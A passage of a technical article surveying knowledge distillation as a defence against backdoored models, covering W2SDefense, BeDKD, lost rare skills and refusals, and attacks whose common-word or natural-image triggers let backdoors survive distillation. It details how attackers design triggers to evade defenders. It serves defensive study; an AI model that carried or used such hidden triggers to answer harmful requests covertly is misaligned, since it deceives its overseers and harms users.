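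The method can also repair models that write text. In one test, Qwen2.5 summarised Chinese radiology reports, and the backdoor trigger made it report no special concern. After LoRA training on clean examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 95.62%. W2SDefense reduced it to 0.19%, using a smaller model of the same type in place of BERT. On maths problems, where the backdoor forced the answer 0, the ASR fell to about 3%.

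W2SDefense requires clean samples with correct labels, a trusted small model and access to the suspect model's weights. The need for labels limits its usefulness, because a defender who has them and can obtain a clean model of the same size can train that model instead, get about the same accuracy and discard the suspect weights. On SST-2, a clean LLaMA3 model reached 95.94% accuracy with ordinary LoRA training, compared with 95.83% for the BadNets-backdoored model after W2SDefense.

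### Teaching a model to reject its own backdoor

BeDKD addresses the lack of coverage by using triggered examples. It is designed for someone who has fine-tuned a model on an untrusted dataset and still has that dataset. Wu and colleagues tested it on BERT classifiers, using 320 clean labelled samples per class in the main tests.

The defender first has to find some of the poisoned examples. To do this, they copy the backdoored model and train the copy on the clean samples with deliberately wrong labels, while a distillation term keeps it close to the original. The copy starts to misclassify clean texts but usually still gives the target label when the trigger is present. The defender then runs both models on the untrusted dataset and looks for texts on which the two models agree.

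Suppose the original model gives a clean film review a 98% probability of being positive and the copy gives it 10%. With two classes, the average difference in probability is 0.88. For a triggered review, the two models might give the target label 99% and 96%, a difference of 0.03. BeDKD treats a text as poisoned if the difference is below a threshold, which the defender sets using clean samples. Wu and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.1 worked best.

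The original backdoored model then serves as a fixed teacher, and the student starts as an exact copy of it. Training alternates between clean and poisoned examples, with two opposite losses:

L(clean) = λ · label loss + (1 − λ) · distillation loss

L(poisoned) = −[λ · label loss + (1 − λ) · distillation loss]

The distillation loss compares the models' probabilities and final hidden states, and λ is 0.3. On clean texts, the student learns to predict the correct label and match the teacher. On poisoned texts, the minus sign reverses this, pushing the student away from both the target label and the teacher's response. In the main tests, about 32 poisoned examples were enough.

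Wu and colleagues compared BeDKD with ordinary fine-tuning and with their own run of W2SDefense. OLID is a set of social media posts that a model classifies as offensive or not. The table shows each task's results averaged over six attacks, again with the ASR first.

| Task | Before | Fine-tuning | W2SDefense | BeDKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.95 / 90.27 | 66.53 / 88.92 | 27.25 / 90.48 | 1.79 / 90.60 |
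| OLID | 97.81 / 80.56 | 84.41 / 79.60 | 17.61 / 79.78 | 1.27 / 81.97 |
| AG's News | 99.19 / 93.63 | 60.47 / 92.58 | 3.34 / 93.95 | 0.81 / 93.52 |

W2SDefense did worse on SST-2 here than in most of the tests in its own paper, but the setups differed somewhat. The suspect model here was BERT, so the clean teacher was no smaller than the student. BeDKD had the lowest average ASR on every task. When Wu and colleagues applied it to models without a backdoor, accuracy fell by about one point, so using it on a clean model by mistake would do little harm.

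The clean samples can come from outside the original dataset. The average attack success rate on OLID was 1.02% with texts from a different hate-speech collection and 1.54% with texts generated by another language model. But the defender needs the poisoned training data to search for triggered examples, so someone who has downloaded only the finished weights can't use the method.

Someone who does have the data can't rely on deleting the poisoned examples and retraining a clean base model instead, because BeDKD's search misses too many of them. On SST-2, it missed 42% of the poisoned texts when the trigger was a sentence structure and 50% when it was a writing style. The missed examples could still plant a backdoor in the new model, whereas the reversed loss works with the few that the search finds. Wu and colleagues leave models that generate text to future work. The first step would need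 to change for those models, since an open-ended answer has no single wrong label to substitute.

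## What useful behaviour does the student lose?

A student can lose useful behaviour because it is too small to do everything the teacher does, has too few samples to learn from, learns from samples that leave out part of the task, or copies the teacher's mistakes. A larger student or better data can reduce most of these losses, but correcting copied mistakes requires an outside source of correct answers.

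### A smaller student

In their ImageNet experiment, Lee and colleagues also distilled teachers without a backdoor. This separates the accuracy lost by removing a backdoor from the accuracy lost by using a smaller model. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent.

| Teacher's backdoor | ResNet50 teacher | ResNet18 student | ResNet18 teacher | Half-width ResNet18 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.74 | 70.50 | 69.76 | 61.89 |
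| BadNets | 76.46 | 70.97 | 69.24 | 61.95 |
| Blend | 75.98 | 70.37 | 68.44 | 62.03 |
| Refool | 75.65 | 70.45 | 68.13 | 61.75 |
| WaNet | 76.19 | 70.75 | 69.20 | 61.75 |

The ResNet18 student distilled from the clean ResNet50 scored 6.2 points below its teacher. Students of backdoored teachers scored between 70.37% and 70.97%, so the backdoor made no clear difference.

The 6.2-point loss comes from using a ResNet18, not from distillation. A ResNet18 trained only on correct labels scored 69.76%, slightly less than the 70.50% it reached as a student of ResNet50, so a defender would lose about as much accuracy with ordinary training.

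A better student design can avoid most of this loss. EfficientNetV2-B0, a newer compact network, scored 76.69% as a student of the clean ResNet50, almost the same as its teacher. A defender also doesn't need to compress the model and can choose a student as large as the teacher. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) supports focusing on the choice of student. In its CIFAR-10 tests, a teacher with twice as many weights but the same accuracy did not improve the student, and only the students with 34 layers gained significantly from distillation.

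### Too few images, or the wrong ones

A full-sized student can still lose accuracy when data are scarce, as the encoders of Han, Song and colleagues did with 5% of the training images. Pang and colleagues measured how the number and origin of the images affect Backdoor Cleansing. Their results for CIFAR-10 classifiers are percentages averaged over six attacks.

| Images used for distillation | Number | Clean accuracy | ASR |
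|---|---|---|---|
| None (suspect model) | – | 92.74 | 97.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 91.59 | 3.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 92.11 | 4.87 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2,500 | 91.06 | 15.32 |
| Tiny-ImageNet++ | 20,000 | 91.99 | 9.71 |
| Traffic signs | 2,500 | 82.59 | 17.99 |

Doubling the number of CIFAR-10 images used for distillation reduced the student's accuracy loss from 1.15 points to 0.63. For traffic sign classifiers, the teachers' accuracy was 97.91%, and the students' was 97.05% with 2,500 images of signs and 98.16% with 5,000.

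These losses are small partly because the student keeps most of the teacher's weights. Li and colleagues' networks that started from random weights did far worse with the same number of images. A defender who wants a student that doesn't start from the teacher's weights therefore needs either a clean pretrained model or much more data than the table suggests.

The student can learn surprisingly well from images in another collection. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs of many kinds of object, and Tiny-ImageNet++ has 20 pictures from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Many of these objects fall outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, but the teacher's probabilities for them are still informative. If the teacher gives a tractor picture probabilities of 0.7 for "truck" and 0.2 for "car", the student learns something about both classes. When Pang and colleagues kept only the teacher's top class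 for each Tiny-ImageNet picture, accuracy fell from 91.06% to 88.77%.

Students distilled on traffic signs did much worse, probably because the signs' simple shapes include few of the features a classifier needs to recognise animals and vehicles. Lee and colleagues saw a larger drop when they distilled ImageNet classifiers on synthetic computer graphics. Those students scored about 15%, compared with 59% to 70% for students distilled on ImageNet photographs. The teachers had a backdoor designed to survive distillation, but Lee's group used the same kind of teacher with both the photographs and the graphics.

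A student distilled on 20,000 images from outside CIFAR-10 recovered nearly all of its accuracy, but its average attack success rate (ASR) was still more than twice that of a student distilled on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images.

### A skill that only 0.1% of prompts use

Clean-data distillation can remove a rare skill for the same reason it removes a backdoor. As in the linear example, weights that the training inputs don't reach stay at their starting values, whether they serve a trigger or a legitimate task.

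Suppose an insurer has downloaded a fine-tuned assistant that answers customers' questions and converts 40 old claim codes into new ones. Only 0.1% of prompts contain an old code, and all 40 codes are equally common. The insurer distils the assistant into a clean student, using a random sample of past prompts.

| Prompts in the sample | Expected prompts with a code | Chance that no prompt has a code | Expected number of codes that never appear |
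|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 39.0 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 35.3 |
| 50,000 | 50 | Almost 0 | 11.5 |

Even with 50,000 prompts, 11 or 12 of the codes never appear in the student's training data. The student can't infer them from the others because the new codes follow no rule. It may also fail to learn codes that appear only once or twice.

An ordinary test would probably miss the problem. A random test set of 2,000 prompts contains about two with a code, so losing the skill completely would lower the overall score by at most about 0.1 points. Wang (2026) argues more generally in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that a student can match the teacher's main score and still lose rare skills, well-calibrated confidence or the ability to refuse harmful requests. Wang proposes that developers list the abilities the student must keep and test each one separately.

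The insurer can solve its problem by adding 2,000 prompts with old codes, 50 for each code. This works because the insurer knows about the skill. If it has kept the official list of codes, it can check the teacher's answers or replace them. But it can't add prompts for a skill it doesn't know the model has. It also can't identify such skills by looking for behaviour that appears only on rare prompts, because a backdoor would look the same.

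The student can keep some skills without seeing examples of them. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment, the student learned to recognise the digit 3 without being shown any 3s. Recognising a 3 builds on the curves and strokes of other digits, whereas converting a claim code depends on an arbitrary fact.

### Why facts can disappear even when prompts ask for them

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested this difference directly. They made 25 tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model can only know an entry by having learned it. The students first learned 20 of the tables and how to do several lookups in a row, each using the previous result.

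One group of teachers then learned the other five tables. Another group learned branching calculations, in which a model has to work out two parts separately before combining them. All the teachers had the same architecture as their students, so student size can't explain the results. During distillation, the students wrote the answers and the teachers scored each token.

Averaged over four models, students of the branching teachers solved 79.10% of problems whose structures were new to both teacher and student. Control students, whose teachers lacked the branching skill, solved 0.72%. But students of the teachers that knew the new tables answered only 13.12% of single lookups in those tables correctly, even though the distillation prompts had used the tables.

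The same pattern appeared with real questions. A Qwen3-4B teacher correctly answered 84.55% of 809 questions about events and facts from 2026. Its student got 11.25% right before distillation and 9.64% afterwards, even though the distillation prompts were the same questions. In competition mathematics, a different teacher scored 43.78%, and its student improved from 17.41% to 23.88% after distillation.

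Tang and Yang trace the loss of facts to the direction of the KL divergence. Their standard method minimises KL(q ‖ p), called reverse KL, whereas the distillation loss described earlier uses KL(p ‖ q), or forward KL. The two directions push the student's logit for token i upwards by these amounts:

forward KL: pᵢ − qᵢ

reverse KL: qᵢ · (KL(q ‖ p) − ln(qᵢ / pᵢ))

Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and a wrong answer 0.01, while the student gives them 0.001 and 0.999. Forward KL raises the right answer's logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.989. For reverse KL the magnitude is only 0.011, because the gradient is multiplied by the student's probability for the right answer.

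Switching to forward KL increased correct lookups in the new tables from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers made almost no difference. Tang and Yang did not try forward KL on the questions about 2026. A defender who needs to keep specialist facts should still prefer forward KL, which Pang's and De Muri's groups use. Reverse KL might also pass on less of a backdoor, since a trigger is another arbitrary association, but these experiments did not include backdoors.

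### General benchmarks and refusals

General abilities changed little when De Muri and colleagues distilled backdoored Llama 2 models on Alpaca's general instructions. The unmodified model scored 74% on ARC, a science benchmark, and 47% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. For five of the six existing backdoors, the students scored 73% or 74% on ARC and 47% to 49% on TruthfulQA.

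Too high a learning rate can do far more damage. De Muri and colleagues used a backdoored teacher to train all of a Llama 3 student's weights at several learning rates. The student scored 60% on MMLU with a rate of 0.00002, 51% with 0.00005 and 38% with 0.0001. With LoRA, it still scored 58% at 0.0002. A defender can detect this loss with an ordinary benchmark, without knowing anything about the backdoor.

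Refusals are harder to preserve. De Muri and colleagues distilled a clean Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters into a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. The teacher answered about 10% of 300 harmful requests. The student answered 10% after distillation on Alpaca and 9% after distillation on either real conversations or programming tasks. After distillation on mathematics, it answered about 20%, roughly 30 more requests than the teacher.

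Distillation on mathematics had the same effect with four backdoored teachers. Without a trigger, these teachers answered 3.1% to 7.4% of harmful requests. Their students answered 13.4% to 22.0% after distillation on mathematics, but at most 9.0% after distillation on the other data. An increase in harmful answers therefore does not by itself show that a backdoor has survived.

Mathematics problems contain nothing to refuse, but that alone does not explain why students trained on them lost their refusals. Programming tasks rarely contain anything to refuse either, and students trained on those tasks kept their refusals. Some other feature of the mathematics data must matter, but De Muri and colleagues did not isolate it.

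A defender can add harmful requests to the distillation data, paired with refusals written by people or a trusted model. Using the suspect teacher's answers would be riskier, because a refusal backdoor acts on harmful requests. The defender should also test the student on harmless requests, since too much refusal training can make it reject them.

### Mistakes copied from the teacher

More data cannot correct a mistake that the teacher makes consistently. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses this by separating the teacher's error from the student's failure to copy the teacher. For squared error on one input, with correct output y, teacher output t and student output s, the separation is:

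(y − s)² = (y − t)² + (t − s)² + 2(y − t)(t − s)

A student that copies the teacher perfectly has the same error as the teacher, but an imperfect copy can have a lower error. For example, if the correct output is 1 and the teacher gives 0.6, the teacher's squared error is 0.16. A student that gives 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09.

Several students in the backdoor experiments copied weaknesses unrelated to the trigger. In De Muri and colleagues' work, a teacher with a backdoor built from common words scored 37% on TruthfulQA, and its student scored 36%. Distillation therefore left the student 11 points below the unmodified model, which scored 47%.

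Heavy poisoning can also lower a teacher's accuracy on clean inputs. When Pang and colleagues increased the share of poisoned images from 10% to 20%, the teacher's clean accuracy fell from 92.8% to 88.6%. Backdoor Cleansing left it at 88.6%, while fine-tuning on correct labels raised it to 89.5%.

Copying a good teacher still helps on balance. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied classifiers that sort jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. When two teachers disagreed about a jet that should have been rejected, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. But distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

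### How closely does the student match the teacher?

Students don't become exact copies of their teachers, even when they have the same architecture. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that the share of test data on which student and teacher gave the same top answer was always below 100%. In the jet experiments, distillation reduced the KL divergence between teacher and student for all 30 pairs, by more than half on average. However, one student with a thousand parameters ended up as far from its teacher as a student trained without distillation.

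A student that agrees more with its teacher doesn't reliably perform better. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found a strong correlation between agreement and the improvement from distillation, but *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement was only weakly related to the student's scores in the language models it tested. A defender can use agreement on clean inputs to check that training worked, but still has to test each required skill.

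Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied these limits at a larger scale, with language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. They could predict a student's loss on ordinary text from its size, the number of distillation tokens and the teacher's own loss. As teachers became more capable, their students improved at first but eventually got worse, and the KL divergence between teacher and student grew. A small student may therefore be a poor replacement for a very strong suspect model, however much clean text the defender has.

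### Cost compared with clean fine-tuning

Distillation requires running the teacher as well as training the student. Training a network on an image takes roughly three times as much computing as classifying that image, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the computing needed for fine-tuning. This is the approximate difference in Pang and colleagues' main test, where both methods used the same number of images and epochs.

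A common estimate for language models is two operations per weight to run a model on one token and six to train it. Distilling an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 3-billion-parameter student would take about 34 billion operations per answer token (16 billion for the teacher and 18 billion for the student). Fine-tuning all the weights of the suspect model would take 48 billion, and distilling it into an 8-billion-parameter student would take 64 billion. These figures leave out the prompts. They also understate the time needed, because the teacher has to generate its answers one token at a time. Fine-tuning avoids that step only if the defender already has suitable answers.

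A student that starts from random weights needs far more data and computing. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the student models made 100 passes over ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, whereas the fine-tuning defence used 1% of those images. The extra data and computing also affected accuracy. Five of the six fine-tuned ResNet50 models scored lower on clean images than their smaller ResNet18 students. The four fine-tuned models with standard triggers scored between 52.5% and 68.4%.

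For language models, starting from random weights means repeating pretraining. Busbridge and colleagues found that if a teacher already exists, as it does here, distillation can match ordinary pretraining with less computing, but only up to an amount of computing that grows with the student's size. With enough data and computing, ordinary pretraining does at least as well. Partly damaging the old weights, as Lee, Foote and colleagues did in their unlearning experiments, can reduce the computing needed but leaves some of the suspect model in place. With a clean pretrained student, the defender only has to generate the teacher's answers and run a few passes of training.

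## Which backdoors survive because ordinary data contain their triggers?

The coverage argument depends on the distillation data not containing the trigger. Rare words and artificial patches usually meet this condition, so the standard backdoors mostly failed to reach the student. But an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary photographs or prompts already contain. The teacher then reacts to the trigger during distillation, and the student copies the reaction. Samples with such a trigger aren't strictly clean, but the defender can't know this, because nobody has tampered with them.

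What the student can learn about a backdoor depends on how much of the trigger appears in ordinary data. If the whole trigger appears, the teacher shows the target behaviour on some ordinary inputs, and the student learns it like any other part of the task. If only parts of the trigger appear, the teacher's answers can stay normal while its probabilities shift slightly towards the target behaviour.

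### Three words that add up

Suppose a language model chooses between an ordinary answer with a fixed score of 8 and the attacker's target answer. Each of three common words in the prompt adds 3 to the target answer's score. One word gives it 3 and two words give it 6, so the ordinary answer still wins. All three words give it 9, and the target answer wins. With n of the words in the prompt, the probability of the target answer is

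P(target) = σ(3n − 8)

The student starts with a weight of 0 on each word, and its training prompts never contain more than one of them.

| Trigger words in the prompt | Teacher's score for the target | P(target), teacher | P(target), student before training | P(target), student after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67% | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| 2 | 6 | 11.9% | 0.03% | 11.9% |
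| 3 | 9 | 73.1% | 0.03% | 73.1% |

When a prompt contains one of the words, the gradient for that word's weight is the student's probability minus the teacher's, about −0.0064. The triggered stop sign in the earlier linear example gave a gradient of −0.945, nearly 150 times as large. But a common word may occur in thousands of prompts, and each one pushes the weight in the same direction until it reaches 3. Once the student has learned the weights for all three words, it gives the target answer when they occur together, even though no training prompt contained more than one of them.

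At a sampling temperature of 0.7, the teacher would write the target answer for about one in 1,270 prompts with a single trigger word. A defender who read the teacher's answers would therefore find almost nothing wrong, and training the student on the text of those answers would again be safer than training it to match the teacher's probabilities.

If the distillation data lacked one of the words, the student would learn the effects of only the other two. A prompt with all three words would then give the target answer a score of 6 and a probability of 12%, so the ordinary answer would still be more likely. The backdoor also transfers to the student only because the teacher adds up the effects of the words. If the teacher responded only to the complete combination, the backdoor would not affect its probabilities on prompts with one word.

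### What earlier attackers had to know

Early attacks designed to survive distillation assumed that the attacker had a lot of information. *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied image classifiers. According to De Muri and colleagues, the attacker in that paper optimised the trigger on a stand-in for the student and had to know the exact dataset the real student would train on.

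Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, made similar assumptions for text classifiers. Their attacker expects the user to distil on the same dataset, into a student with the same type of architecture as the teacher. The trigger consists of words that occur in the target class's training texts but not in those of other classes. Across five tasks and nine students, the student's attack success rate ranged from 60% to almost 100% and averaged 83%.

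Part of that effect doesn't come from a backdoor, since Cheng and colleagues found that their triggers still worked when the teacher was clean. This is plausible because a few words of praise can make any classifier more likely to call a bad review positive. In another test, one student's ASR ranged from 50% to 90% depending on the distillation settings, and no setting gave a lower ASR than training without the teacher. *BackWeak* (2025) argues more broadly that many earlier attacks on distillation use perturbations strong enough to mislead models that have no backdoor. Tests of these attacks therefore need the same control as the encoder experiments, a student distilled from a clean teacher.

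Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, gave their attacker much less information. The attacker can tamper with a small part of a large, untrusted dataset but doesn't know which model the victim will train on it. The victim then distils this model on a smaller, trusted dataset that the attacker can't see. The trigger is high variance in brightness, roughly high contrast. Every collection of photographs has some high-contrast images, so the teacher assigns some of the trusted images to the target class, and the student learns from those outputs.

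With 1% of the training images poisoned, the teacher's attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 99.7%. Its students, including one with a different architecture, had ASRs between 99.0% and 99.8%. On traffic signs, the teacher's ASR was 96.2%, and the students' were 85.3%, 99.9% and 100%. Another version of the attack, which leaves the labels correct, had an ASR of at least 94.3% in every student. Four attacks without natural triggers had ASRs of at most 3.5% after the same distillation.

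Liu and colleagues argue that the backdoor survives a change of dataset because image variance has about the same distribution across datasets. Their test of this is weak because they distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher on CINIC-10, which includes CIFAR-10 images. They also don't report how often a clean classifier predicts the target class for images with raised contrast, so their ASRs lack a control that Cheng's results show is needed.

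### A trigger made of common words

De Muri and colleagues built a composite trigger like the three words in the example. Each word is common in distillation prompts, but all three rarely occur together. The attacker trains the teacher directly and tries to guess which public dataset the defender will use. An exact guess helps but isn't necessary.

In the main experiments, a clean student model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, learned to match the token probabilities of a backdoored teacher, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. One backdoor made the teacher answer harmful requests (ASR 99.0%, FTR 3.1%), and another made it answer in French (ASR 92.1%, FTR 4.4%).

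The attacker had chosen the words with Alpaca in mind. The table shows results for a defender using Alpaca, programming tasks, real conversations from ShareGPT, or mathematics problems. The last two columns give the student's ASR and FTR, in per cent.

| Distillation data | Occurrences of each word per 1,000 samples | Harmful answers | French answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 88, 104, 73 | 23.9 / 1.9 | 62.8 / 1.9 |
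| Programming | 102, 220, 8 | 8.9 / 2.3 | 50.2 / 1.9 |
| ShareGPT | 68, 32, 12 | 7.8 / 2.2 | 13.4 / 3.5 |
| Mathematics | 17, 76, 0.3 | 24.0 / 15.8 | 10.6 / 0.2 |

The French backdoor transferred best from the two datasets in which its trigger words were most common overall. The frequency of the rarest word doesn't strictly limit transfer, since that word was slightly more common in ShareGPT than in the programming tasks, where the ASR was much higher.

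The backdoor for harmful requests transferred less well. The trigger raised the share of harmful answers by 22 percentage points after distillation on Alpaca, but by 6 to 8 points with the other datasets. The 24.0% for mathematics overstates the transfer, because distillation on mathematics weakens the student's refusals even when the teacher is clean.

An attacker who prepared for Alpaca, ShareGPT and programming tasks together was more successful on ShareGPT, where the student's ASR reached 59.9% for harmful requests and 67.9% for French. On Alpaca, it fell to 16.9% and 31.1%. In these tests, the prompt included every word in the attacker's pool, up to nine instead of three, and the extra words may explain part of the increase.

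To test whether the common words cause the backdoors to transfer, De Muri and colleagues split the Alpaca prompts by whether they contained any of the three words. They first distilled students only on prompts without the words, then gradually added prompts with them. Both backdoors transferred more strongly as more prompts contained a trigger word.

This result alone doesn't show that single words are enough, because 128 of Alpaca's 52,000 prompts contain all three words. The French teacher would answer most of these in French, giving the student direct examples of the target behaviour. The researchers therefore ran a further test in which they added the prompts with three words first, then those with two, then those with one. They attribute most of the transfer to prompts with a single word, probably because there are many more of them.

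The next table compares different pairs of models, all distilled on Alpaca. Each cell again shows the ASR and the FTR.

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers, teacher | Harmful answers, student | French answers, teacher | French answers, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B | 99.0 / 3.1 | 23.9 / 1.9 | 92.1 / 4.4 | 62.8 / 1.9 |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 96.3 / 3.1 | 25.3 / 5.1 | 89.8 / 4.1 | 62.8 / 1.9 |
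| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 98.4 / 4.3 | 63.3 / 45.3 | 82.9 / 2.8 | 49.7 / 1.7 |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 98.1 / 4.0 | 20.7 / 21.1 | 89.8 / 4.1 | 68.6 / 3.3 |

The Qwen student had the highest ASR for harmful requests, but it also answered 45.3% of them without the trigger. An ordinary safety test would reveal this before deployment. The trigger made no difference to the Mistral student, which had become less likely to refuse in general, so its ASR of 20.7% isn't evidence of a backdoor. De Muri and colleagues don't report how these two students would have behaved after distillation from a clean teacher, so distillation itself may have weakened their refusals.

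The French backdoor did pass to Mistral, with an ASR of 68.6% and few French answers otherwise. Choosing a student from a different developer therefore doesn't solve the problem. (The two Llama students have identical French results in the paper, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

The backdoors in the Llama 3.1 teachers were hard to detect from benchmark scores. MMLU fell from 68% to 65% or 66%, and ARC hardly changed. TruthfulQA fell from 55% to between 45% and 47% with the backdoor for harmful requests, but not with the French backdoor.

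### A pattern that photographs already contain

Lee and colleagues tested natural triggers on ImageNet classifiers. The attacker controls the teacher's training but not the student's training or architecture. One trigger is a small pattern in the corner of the image, and the other is a coarse pattern of light and dark across the whole image. The attacker found patterns that a few per cent of the training photographs already matched and changed only those photographs' labels. In the main tests, about 5% of the photographs matched the corner pattern and about 3% matched the coarse pattern.

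Each cell in the table shows the ASR and the clean accuracy in per cent.

| Trigger | ResNet50 teacher | ResNet18 student | ResNet18 teacher | Half-width ResNet18 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 76.74 | – / 70.50 | – / 69.76 | – / 61.89 |
| Corner pattern | 99.95 / 73.12 | 96.23 / 68.52 | 99.93 / 67.22 | 94.83 / 59.43 |
| Coarse pattern | 100 / 74.62 | 96.65 / 70.08 | 100 / 68.17 | 98.96 / 60.61 |

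All four students had an attack success rate (ASR) above 94%, whereas the same procedure reduced the ASR of the standard triggers to below 1%. The backdoors also transferred to other architectures, with ASRs from 84.6% to 96.2% in students based on EfficientNetV2-B0 and DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer. The DeiT students had even trained on heavily altered images, including mixtures of several photographs.

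The natural triggers reduced the ResNet50 teacher's accuracy by 3.6 and 2.1 points. Losses of about this size are expected, because a classifier with 76.74% accuracy loses about 3.8 points if 5% of the test photographs match the corner pattern and the teacher assigns all of them to the target class. An attacker can avoid most of this loss with a rarer pattern. When only 1% of the photographs matched the coarse pattern, the ResNet18 teacher had an ASR of 99.68% and an accuracy of 69.77%, the same as a clean model. In a smaller experiment, however, the ASR sometimes fell when a very small share of the photographs matched.

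Lee and colleagues explain the transfer with the channel measurements described earlier. The corner pattern's top four channels ranked at the 79th percentile on clean images, so the student had many chances to copy them. The coarse pattern's top four ranked only at the 28th percentile, not far above the 21st for Blend, which almost disappeared in the student. With the top eight channels, the gap was wider, with the coarse pattern at the 52nd percentile and Blend at the 22nd. The measurements support the explanation, but how strongly depends on how many channels are counted.

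### Can a defender choose safer data?

The results suggest several changes to the distillation data, but researchers have tested only some of them, usually with information that a defender wouldn't have. De Muri and colleagues left defences to future work in one version of their paper and added a study of possible defences in a later version.

Changing the source of the data has had mixed results. When Lee and colleagues distilled their ImageNet teachers on COCO, a different collection of photographs, the ASR was 100% for both patterns. With synthetic computer graphics it was 94.8% and 100%, although those students were too inaccurate to be useful. When De Muri and colleagues switched from Alpaca to mathematics data, the French backdoor's ASR fell from 62.8% to 10.6%, but the switch also damaged refusals.

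A new data source can contain the trigger more often than the original data. Lee and colleagues counted how many photographs matched the coarse pattern after various kinds of image damage. The share was 3% in the original data, 0.23% with artificial snow and 32.37% with artificial fog. They didn't distil students on these images. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* reports that a backdoor can also pass to a student through out-of-domain images that contain no trigger. Its proposed defence keeps suspicious samples away from the teacher.

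Removing the target class from the distillation data worked in one test. Lee and colleagues distilled students on 50 ImageNet classes, and the ASRs were 94.68% and 99.96% when the target class was among them. Both fell to zero when it was left out, and clean accuracy stayed above 88%. They conclude that removing the class also removed the images that revealed the rule. That explanation doesn't fit the corner pattern well, because the photographs that match the pattern are spread over many classes. The student may instead have had no output for the missing class, in which case it could never have predicted the target, with or without a backdoor. They don't say whether it had one. A defender would also have to know which class to remove and do without it afterwards.

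**Removing words or images** has only indirect support. De Muri and colleagues found that backdoors transferred least when they left out every prompt containing a trigger word. This removed at most 27% of Alpaca, but the researchers knew which words to look for. A defender would have to remove or replace many common words and hope that at least one was in the trigger. For INK, the equivalent would be to leave out images with unusual variance. Liu and colleagues discuss this but don't test it, and they point out that an attacker could use a different statistic, which the defender would have to guess.

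Copying the teacher less closely can also weaken a backdoor. When Lee and colleagues weighted the teacher's probabilities and the correct labels equally, instead of favouring the teacher, the corner pattern's ASR in the half-width student fell from 94.83% to 52.51%, and clean accuracy rose by 1.5 points. The coarse pattern's ASR fell only to 94.82%. For language models, De Muri and colleagues found that one pass over Alpaca instead of two reduced the ASR for harmful requests from 23.9% to 12.8% without lowering the MMLU score. The French backdoor still had an ASR of 58.0% after one pass. High learning rates raised the ASR for harmful requests, which was 78.9% at the highest rate tested.

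A defender can also look for signs of natural triggers before training a student by counting how often the teacher predicts each class. A classifier for 1,000 equally common classes should assign about 0.1% of the images to each. If 5% of the images contain a natural trigger, the target class may receive about 50 times its expected share. Lee and colleagues don't report these counts. The check would work less well on CIFAR-10, where each class normally receives 10% of the images and an extra 1% would be hard to notice. It also requires the backdoor to be active in the teacher. *Taught Well Learned Ill* describes backdoors that stay dormant in the teacher and become active only in the student, even when the distillation data is clean.

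A defender could also compare students distilled on different datasets. Suppose the defender distils the French teacher into one student on Alpaca and another on mathematics. Both answer nearly all ordinary prompts in English, so a small random sample would show little difference. But the defender could give both students all 52,000 Alpaca prompts. Of the 128 prompts that contain all three trigger words, the Alpaca student would answer about 80 in French and the mathematics student about 14, by a rough estimate from the published ASRs. The prompts on which the students disagree would then help identify the trigger words.

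The same comparison would probably miss the backdoor for harmful requests, because Alpaca contains few requests that a model should refuse. It would also work less well against an attacker who had prepared for every dataset the defender used.

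## What happens if a few triggered inputs are in the distillation data?

Triggers can occur naturally in unaltered data, but an attacker can also plant them in prompts or images that a defender is likely to use for distillation. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't reliably find the planted samples.

Distillation data often comes from someone else. A model's publisher may offer recommended prompts along with the weights, and public collections take text and images from the open web, where anyone can post. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a backdoored language model and gets a few triggered prompts into the distillation data. The attacker supplies no answers to these prompts and doesn't control the student's training.

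The triggers were uncommon words in background sentences. One harmful request began by mentioning an atlas that lay open beside some notes, and the clean version said "map" instead of "atlas". Suppose 50 of 10,000 prompts contain such a word. A defender who reads 100 prompts at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 50, and even one who saw a trigger would have little reason to suspect it. Deleting all harmful requests would remove these prompts, but a defender who wants the student to keep refusing harmful requests may need some in the data.

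### Fifty prompts out of ten thousand

Fu and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student answered each batch of prompts with its latest weights and the teacher scored each token of the answers. The students started from the developers' original chat models, so they had no backdoor at first. Each trained on about 10,000 prompts over 150 updates.

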